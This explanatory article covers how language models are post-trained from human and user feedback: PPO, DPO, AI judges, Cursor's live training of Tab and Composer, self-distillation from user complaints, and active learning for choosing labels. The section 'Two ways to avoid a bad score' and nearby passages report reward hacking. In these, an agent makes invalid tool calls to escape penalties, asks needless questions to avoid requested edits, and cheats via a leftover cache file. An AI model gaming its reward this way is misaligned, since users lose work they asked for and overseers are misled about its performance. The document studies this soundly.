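Developers can't apply the formula for the optimum directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Instead, they approach the optimum in small steps, and early systems mostly did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the program subtracts the penalty. PPO then makes the answer more likely if the result is better than another model, the value function, predicted, and less likely if it is worse. It also limits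 how far the policy can move in one step. Running all these models and sampling new answers throughout training makes PPO computationally demanding, as Liu and colleagues note. Training also changes weights that all prompts share, so a shift on refund questions can affect answers to other questions. The formula doesn't account for this effect.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts by turning the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

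$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the request and not on the answer. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, the term cancels. Without it, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward of $s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ for each answer. A developer can therefore compute the loss from the policy, the reference model and a stored list of comparisons:

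$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

In the refund example with $\beta$ at 0.2, the right answer rose from 0.1 to 0.943 and the wrong one fell from 0.9 to 0.057. Putting these numbers into the bracket gives 1, the reward gap the example began with. The policy's movement away from the reference model therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until that reward fits people's choices. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the implied reward ranks the rejected answer higher. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

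They tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion weights, so it remained unclear which method works better at larger scale. Liu and colleagues conclude from later theory that DPO suits a policy flexible enough to represent people's preferences, while an explicit reward model can have the advantage when comparisons are scarce or the assumed formula is wrong. DPO relies on the same formula, so it has the same problem when people judge by different scales.

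### Old comparisons and new answers

A developer can collect comparisons once and train on them, or collect new ones on the current model's answers after each round of training. Suppose people have compared the refund bot's wrong 90-day rule with the right rule, and training has made the wrong rule rare. The bot may now start telling customers to ask at the airport, an answer that was previously too rare for anyone to have judged. The stored comparisons contain no judgement of that answer for DPO to learn from. PPO will sample it, but the reward model has to score it without having been trained on any judgement of it. The developer would need a new round of comparisons to find out what people think of it.

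When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, the policies did poorly. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The preferences in this test came from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play, and the policy then reached situations where the missing part mattered.

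Language models start from a much better policy than an untrained Pong player, so the effect may be milder for them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers could keep alternating between collecting comparisons and training, but most of their own comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Later developers repeated the cycle more often. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 over six rounds. In each round, the developers fitted a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers and then applied DPO. The best models from each round generated the answers for the next.

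Lambert considers such on-policy data particularly important, though he says the need for it is not well documented. It is also hard to buy. He describes a small contract with a data company that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. If a developer isn't ready to train when the batches arrive, the comparisons may be out of date by the time they are used. This is a serious constraint for a deployed model, because each update makes the earlier comparisons a slightly less accurate description of the model people are using.

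### AI judges and automatic checks

How much of this work people still do is partly a trade secret, though the direction of change is clear. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human comparisons along with its collection methods.

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from human comparisons. Two years later, according to Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Apple, Meta and Nvidia had all settled on a mixture of human preference labels and model-generated data. In late 2024, the open model Tülu 3 added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. DeepSeek's R1 made such checks the main training signal in January 2025. By 2026, as Lambert and Timbers describe, several developers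 were training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then training one general model to match the relevant specialist on each task. Their outlines of the 2026 recipes show no separate stage for human comparisons, though the broader stages may still include some.

In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) still counts preference training among the three main methods, alongside fine-tuning on examples and verifiable rewards. But in his diagram of modern training, a reward model or an AI judge scores each round of new answers.

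An AI judge is a language model that receives a request, one or more answers and written criteria, and then scores the answers or picks the best. People write the criteria but don't have to read every pair. Rafailov and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of summaries from models trained with DPO and PPO. It agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. With the simpler instructions, however, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which the agreement rate alone would not have revealed, and the researchers had to ask it about conciseness as well. Individual people's mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a single judge's bias towards length consistently pushes the policy towards longer answers.

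Automatic checks don't depend on taste, but they cover fewer cases. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run a piece of code, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. It could also check whether the refund bot's reply gives the deadline in the airline's policy, but not whether the reply was tactful to someone whose grandmother had just died.

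Developers still pay people to judge and teach. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI employs human trainers, some of whom cheated by using AI. If they did this when making comparisons, some of the data that developers count as human came from a model. Some of people's work has also shifted to writing prompts and setting very difficult tasks, which Lambert names as the other main uses of human data today. A customer's complaint about a refund would now probably enter training as a new prompt with a check on the deadline, or as a criterion for an AI judge.

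## Learning from the reactions of users

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, but OpenAI paid contractors to judge the answers. A company can also learn from how its customers react. For example, a programmer may keep or delete a suggested line of code, and a chatbot user may rephrase a question or complain. This feedback is implicit if the developer infers a judgement from what people do anyway, and explicit if people give the judgement on purpose, such as by clicking a thumbs-down.

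Users often know better than contractors what they need, and they soon find out whether the model's code runs. Far more users than contractors give feedback, and nobody has to pay them. But a user normally reacts to a single answer, so the reaction depends partly on how strict that user is. Comparisons between answers reduce this problem.

A reaction can depend on the person and the moment as well as on the answer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used records from 21 programmers who had reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point. A program predicted whether they would accept a suggestion with 62% accuracy without those labels and 84% with them. A rejected suggestion may have been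 good code that arrived while the programmer was busy with something else.

### Teaching a model when to suggest code

Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which tries to predict the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions break their concentration. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company used programmers' reactions to suggestions to teach the model when to show one.

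They illustrate the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. At 40% the average is 0.15, and at 10% it is -0.15, so it is better to suggest nothing. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and -0.4 for rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

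To train the model on these rewards, Cursor used a policy gradient method. The model behaves partly at random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. In symbols, for a situation $s$, an action $a$ and a reward $R$, the weights move in the direction

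$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The gradient on the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the change to the weights that would most increase the probability of the action, and the reward sets the size of that change and whether to apply it or reverse it. A single reaction is weak evidence, but the average over many reactions changes the weights in the right direction. Suppose the model makes a suggestion in 50 of 100 similar situations and programmers accept 20 of the 50. The accepted suggestions add 15 to the total reward and the rejected ones subtract 7.5, so training makes the model more likely to offer suggestions in such situations. If programmers accept only 5, the total is -7.5 and training makes it less likely to.

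The formula averages over the current model's actions, so the method needs on-policy data. After an update, the stored reactions reflect the previous model's behavior, just as stored comparisons do in RLHF. Cursor therefore had to release each version to users before taking the next training step. According to Jackson and colleagues, releasing a version and collecting the reactions took one and a half to two hours.

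The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Programmers who had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before would now accept about 253 of 790. They would get about as much useful code with about 210 fewer unwanted interruptions.

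### What acceptance leaves out

The accept rate can also rise even when users lose suggestions they want. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tested a separate filter, which predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones, on records from 535 users of GitHub's tool Copilot. With one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers calculated that the accept rate would double from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expected this to be an overestimate. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users accepted 225, and the filter would have hidden about 46 of those, a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The accept rate would still have risen to 38%, because 179 of the remaining 471 suggestions were accepted.

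Rewarding acceptance can also favour very short suggestions, because longer ones are more likely to contain an error. If each line of a ten-line suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, the whole suggestion is right only about 60% of the time. The same researchers trained a model to predict acceptance, took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, and tested which opening portion of each solution scored highest. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring portion fell within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40 of those, it was a single token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A suggestion that short, such as "return", is of little use to a programmer.

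Developers can get more information by looking at what the user finally wrote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system that did this for code completion at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When the model received a request, the system recorded the code before and after the cursor, then tracked what the programmer wrote in between until they moved elsewhere or changed the surrounding code. A language model shortened the result to about the length of one suggestion, and further checks removed broken code and passwords. The developers fine-tuned the completion model to produce what was left. Some examples contained no code, to teach the model when to suggest nothing, but too many of these made it withhold suggestions too often.

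Over five months of live use, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The developers kept changing the system, so this is a trend rather than a controlled comparison. The share of users' code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. The method also assumes that the final code is right, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick workaround the programmer means to replace. Still, programmers usually have to make their code work. Moffatt could not have corrected Air Canada's chatbot in this way, because he didn't know the right refund rule.

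### From reaction to release in five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Much of its training took place in simulation, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes practice environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. Because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers, Cursor also trained Composer on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

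Cursor first collected billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turned their reactions into rewards. It then updated the weights and ran a set of automatic tests to check whether the model had become worse at anything. If the results were good, Cursor released the new version and began the next cycle. Each cycle took about five hours, so Cursor could release several versions a day and train almost entirely on-policy. Tablan and colleagues considered re-evaluating a model after every update too costly for many organisations. Cursor kept that cost down by automating the tests, although such tests find only the kinds of faults they were designed to detect.

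In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explain why live training didn't replace simulation. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which gives a much more precise measure of how well it does. A real request gets only one attempt, and a customer has to deal with the result if it is strange. Live training also left processors idle for long periods. And it can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model long enough for it to learn from them.

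Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares users of one version with users of another. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say how much the two satisfaction measures overlap with the reward. If the reward already counted kept edits, the test shows that training achieved its target, but it is weaker evidence that programmers got more done.

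### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways that Cursor didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. One way involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns -1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task earns -0.6 on average, while making an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

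The other trick was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward function never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. A reward of zero for silence works well in Tab, where nobody has asked for a suggestion, but Composer should be penalized for avoiding work that users have requested.

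The needless questions could even have raised the share of edits that users kept, one of the results in the A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it replaces the 20 riskiest edits with questions, and users would have kept ten of those, it now makes 80 edits and users keep 70. The share kept rises from 80% to 87.5%, although users get ten fewer useful edits. Cursor therefore also needed to track how often Composer made edits.

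Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

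That last point assumes that the reward captures what users want, but both tricks worked because it did not. The two cases also give little support to the claim about users. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't count against the model. The company credits monitoring, not complaints, for catching the needless questions.

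Developers have also caught reward hacking without live users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained partly with simulated users, some of whom left out information so that it had to ask. It then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers noticed and reduced this by penalising needless questions and requests for clarification that took the place of an answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a later version of Composer cheated in simulated tasks that required it to rebuild deleted features. In one, it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor discovered this using AI monitoring agents.

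Unlike a simulation, live users can object to faults that no designer foresaw. But someone has to collect their objections and check them against a measure that isn't part of the reward. Users also have no reason to object to a reward hack they enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Cursor expects this kind of feedback to change as agents work for longer without supervision. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Users who return after several hours will react less often, and it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many decisions caused the reaction. But their judgement should be clearer, because they will be reacting to a finished piece of work.

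### Learning from what users write

Developers can often learn what was wrong with a suggestion from a user's written complaint, but not from a rejection alone. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues tried to use such replies in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). Their chatbot estimated how satisfied the user was. If the conversation seemed to be going well, it saved the user's messages as examples to imitate. If it seemed to have made a mistake, it asked what it should have said and learned from the answer.

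In 2022 Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public, partly to gather feedback for improving it. Users could rate its messages and say what was wrong with them. Some deliberately provoked it, so Meta had to work out whose feedback to trust. A year later the company trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers tried to infer satisfaction from signs such as the length of a user's reply.

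Jin and colleagues examined how often people give useful feedback unprompted. They used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had another model classify the users' messages. In about 27% of messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. In experiments that Amershi and colleagues describe, people training robots gave more praise than criticism. Chatbot users seem to do the opposite, perhaps because those who get what they want leave.

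They then turned these messages into preference comparisons in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites its answer using the user's follow-up, and DPO training treats the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In the second, which covers requests without a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using a summary of what that user has liked in past conversations. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

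The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on stored conversations, not in a running product. They kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so a complaint could follow an answer that didn't have the fault. Even so, ten people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained models to the original Llama nearly three-quarters of the time.

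The users' feedback explains only part of this improvement. An AI judge preferred the original Llama's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time, and training on user-guided rewrites raised this to 52%. In a control experiment, the model wrote its second answers from scratch, without seeing the users' feedback, and training on these still raised the figure to 46.3%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers left out the step in which reward models remove poor examples. They had found that some of the feedback in the data was harmful, and some contradicted the user's own earlier request.

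A chatbot can often correct itself once a user complains, but only for the rest of that conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation, which trains the model to behave as if it had seen the complaint even when it hasn't. The method needs neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for yes or no only. The program shows the model the original question together with this objection and calculates how likely each token of the old answer would now be. For the token in position $i$, the training signal is

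$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability given the conversation and the answer so far, and $q_i$ is its probability when the model also sees the user's follow-up. Suppose the probability of going on after "YES" is 0.6 without the objection and 0.03 with it. The signal is then $\log 0.05 \approx -3$, and training makes the model much less likely to go on. The word "YES" itself keeps roughly its old probability. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

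If the user's next message is unrelated to the model's answer, the training signal is close to zero. For example, the model hardly changes when a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4.

The researchers tested the method on 14,000 stored WildChat conversations, most of which contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Four other scores also rose slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but became slightly worse at hard math and coding problems. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%, so the gains came from the users' replies.

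Older OpenAI models had written those answers, so the data were off-policy, and the researchers couldn't correct for this without the probabilities that the older models had assigned to each token. They tested on-policy learning with simulated users. After 50 interactions with one who liked short, casual answers, the model beat its original version over 85% of the time. These experiments don't show that the method works as well when thousands of real users with different wishes all change the same model.

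Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, but with hints instead of users' complaints. If the agent called a tool that didn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done after reading the list. This corrected one bad step in a session that might contain hundreds of good ones.

A user's message may also ask for something that other users don't want. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* builds on self-distillation by training two small sets of added weights. One set learns corrections that any good answer to the request would need, such as the correct date. The other set learns when an optional improvement, such as an analogy, would suit the request and is still missing. This work, too, used stored or simulated feedback.

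Sorting feedback by how widely it applies doesn't show whether the user is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that self-distillation can't by itself distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the user's follow-up to the model, so that the model could discount some user requests, but they did not test this.

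## Choosing which cases to ask people about

Users' reactions cost a company almost nothing, but users rarely react to errors they can't see. Paid reviewers or experts can look for such errors, but they cost much more. Some labelling is also very slow. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of recorded speech can take nearly seven hours. A company with 10,000 conversations a day and staff who can read only 1,000 of them therefore has to choose which ones to read.

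In active learning, the learning system helps choose which cases to ask people about. It usually starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It trains a model, scores each case in the pool by how useful a label would be, asks a person about the highest-scoring cases, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. A deployed model can also score cases as they arrive and immediately decide whether to ask about them. Some early systems made up their own cases instead. Settles recounts that one system learning to read handwriting showed people many images with no recognisable character.

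### Four rules and three claims

Suppose an airline's model sorts refund claims into "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents". The developer trains four versions of the model on slightly different samples of past claims and averages their probabilities. The airline can ask an expert about only one of three new claims.

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of pay, refuse, ask | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | |
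| Probability of "pay" in each version | 0.40 in all four | 0.53, 0.53, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | |
| Least confidence: highest average probability | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.70 | A |
| Smallest margin: gap between the top two | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | B |
| Disagreement: votes of the four versions | 4 to 0 | 2 to 2 | 3 to 1 | B |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.001 | 0.41 | C |

The least-confidence rule picks the claim whose most probable label has the lowest probability. The margin rule picks the claim with the smallest gap between its two most probable labels. This is claim B, where "pay" and "refuse" are almost equally probable. The disagreement rule takes the most probable label from each version and picks the claim where those labels are most evenly split.

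Expected information gain measures how much an answer would reveal about which version to trust. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If version $k$ of $K$ gives the probabilities $p_k$, the gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$G(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

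For claim C, this is 0.88 minus 0.47, or 0.41 bits. If all four versions seemed equally likely to be the best beforehand and the expert says "refuse", the chance that the dissenting version is the best rises from 25% to 75%. The versions split evenly on claim B, but each is close to undecided, so neither answer would be strong evidence against any of them. The four versions agree exactly on claim A, so an answer couldn't help choose between them.

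The model may be uncertain about a claim like A because the passenger left out the flight date, and then the expert can't settle it either. Choosing claims by information gain avoids such cases, but it requires several versions of the model, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. A chatbot's replies also don't fall into three classes, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty more roughly, for example from the probabilities of several sampled answers.

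### From a thousand labels to ten

Active learning saves the most labelling when the model only has to find a cut-off. Suppose the airline's staff pay compensation for delays above some cut-off between 0 and 1,000 minutes, and the model must locate it to within a minute, or 0.001 of the range. If staff label $n$ delays picked at random, the nearest labelled delay on either side of the cut-off will typically be about $1/n$ of the range away, so getting within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

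Binary search finds the cut-off in about 10 questions. The system first asks about a delay of 500 minutes. If staff would pay, the cut-off must be lower, so the system next asks about 250 minutes; otherwise it asks about 750. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers divide it by 1,024. The advantage grows with the precision required. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million.

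This result assumes that a single cut-off separates the cases perfectly and that the teacher always answers truthfully. A wrong answer to the first question sends the other nine questions into the wrong half. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93% and requires 30 answers, still far fewer than 1,000.

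Repetition helps only with accidental mistakes. Staff may also consider things the model can't see, such as whether a passenger missed a funeral, and then no cut-off will match all their decisions. Let $\nu$ be the share of cases that even the best available rule gets wrong, and suppose the learner's error rate must be within $\epsilon$ of that. Dasgupta shows that when $\nu$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, random labelling needs roughly $d\nu/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ measures how complex the candidate rules are. For some problems, any active learner needs at least about $d\nu^2/\epsilon^2$. Active learning then reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about $1/\nu$, which is ten if the best rule errs on 10% of cases and only about three if it errs on 30%.

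Human preferences are fairly noisy by this standard. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as we would expect if each matched the majority view on about 84% of comparisons. That would put $\nu$ at 0.16 or more and the saving at about sixfold or less.

How many labels this saves on real tasks varies a good deal. In an experiment Settles describes, a program learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if the messages were chosen by uncertainty and 73% if they were chosen at random.

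*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a much larger figure from Google's advertising business, for training models that detect unsafe adverts. A language model first labels a large pool of adverts. The method then groups similar adverts, finds the groups where "safe" and "unsafe" labels overlap, and sends only those borderline adverts to human experts. Google fine-tunes the model on the experts' answers and repeats the process. This reduced the training data by up to 10,000 times with no loss of performance, though some of the saving may come from the experts' greater care rather than from the choice of adverts.

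### Which two answers, and which annotator

In RLHF, the developer has to choose a pair of answers to show, and may also choose who compares them. Liu and colleagues explain this choice using Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation narrows down unknown quantities. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by its features, such as accuracy and warmth, and training has to find the weight of each feature. For a pair $q$, let $\Delta\phi(q)$ be the list of differences between the two answers' features, and $p(q)$ the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The information in the comparison is

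$$I(q) = p(q)\,[1-p(q)]\;\Delta\phi(q)\,\Delta\phi(q)^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one has a 99% chance of winning. With the same feature differences, about 25 one-sided comparisons provide as much information as one even comparison. The rest of the formula is a matrix that depends on which features differ between the two answers.

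The D-optimal criterion picks the set of pairs $Q$ that maximises

$$\log\det \sum_{q \in Q} I(q).$$

The larger the determinant, the smaller the region in which the true weights probably lie. Suppose the developer can ask about four pairs, all even contests, and each pair differs by one unit in either accuracy or warmth. If all four pairs test warmth, the determinant is $1 \times 0 = 0$, because the answers give no information about accuracy. Three pairs on warmth and one on accuracy give $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$, and two of each give $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Maximizing the determinant therefore spreads the questions over everything the reward model has to learn.

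Annotators also differ in consistency, which a common model represents with a number $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference before the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability. On a near-tie, the information from a choice grows with $\beta^2$, so an annotator with $\beta = 2$ provides four times as much as one with $\beta = 1$. But if one answer's reward is 3 points higher, the more consistent annotator's choice is almost certain in advance and provides less information than the other annotator's (0.010 against 0.045, for one unit of feature difference). So it makes sense to save the most consistent annotators for close calls.

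An annotator who judges refund rules well may judge tone badly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) allows an annotator's consistency to vary by subject, and uses the D-optimal criterion to choose conversations and annotators together. In its experiments, this worked better than choosing only the conversations, only the annotators, or choosing at random.

Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal selection depends on how uncertain a reward difference is, but not on whether that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose the model estimates one pair's reward difference at 3, give or take 2, and another's at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is positive across its whole range of 1 to 5, so the first answer wins. The second difference could be anywhere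 from -0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could win. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result. Here the scores are $2 - 3 = -1$ and $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so it picks the second pair.

Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels when most comparisons are easy. For example, in a set of 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 might have a reward difference of 1 and one a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule based only on the margin of error would need about 10,000 labels to get every winner right, while Zhao and Jun's would need about 200.

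### Gains in some trials and none in another

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on people's recorded choices between chatbot answers, from a dataset published by Anthropic. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final scoring layer, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule led to more accurate predictions of people's other choices than random selection or four other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved little, while choosing the smallest estimated difference started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot, so it is unclear how much a chatbot would have improved.

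In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the comparisons they selected. For each prompt, 30 models wrote answers, a reward model estimated the answers' quality and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two answers for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.506 to 0.552 with random pairs, and to 0.633 with a rule that paired an answer likely to be very good with one likely to be very bad. With this rule and a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons improved the model more than 60,000 random ones.

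A rule that picked the most uncertain pairs reached only 0.522, worse than picking pairs at random. DPO makes the rejected answer less likely, so if both answers are good, it may teach the model to avoid a good one. The judge's label is also more likely to be wrong when the answers are close. Both are reasons to avoid near-ties when fine-tuning a policy, even though near-ties help a reward model learn exactly where people's preferences change.

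Some of the improvement didn't require active learning. Melikidze and colleagues also tried always pairing an answer from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and assuming the larger model's was better. This method needed no labels and reached 0.643. However, the same pairs produced a poor reward model, and the method did much worse with two other training algorithms.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights using online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers throughout training. Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5.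 With the full GPT-5 as judge, the largest model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones. Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing and training from 9 seconds to 181.

| Trial | Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Stored pairs | People | More accurate reward model |
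| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | An AI judge | Better fine-tuned model from a sixth of the labels or fewer |
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain, and 20.2 times the computing time |

The source of the answers may explain much of the conflict. Thirty models of different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so there are many pairs that suit a rule based on contrast. Answers from a single model resemble one another, and since they come from the policy being trained, almost any pair is relevant to it. The rules also differed in how they estimated quality, with Melikidze and colleagues using a reward model that was updated with each new batch of labels and Oh and colleagues using the policy's own probabilities. Neither group tested the other's rule on its own answers, so this explanation is still a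 guess.

Oh and colleagues also found that a model's win rate could rise even as the model got much worse. With the weakest judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. In one run with a different judge, the small model Gemma-2B wrote shorter and shorter replies until all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%.

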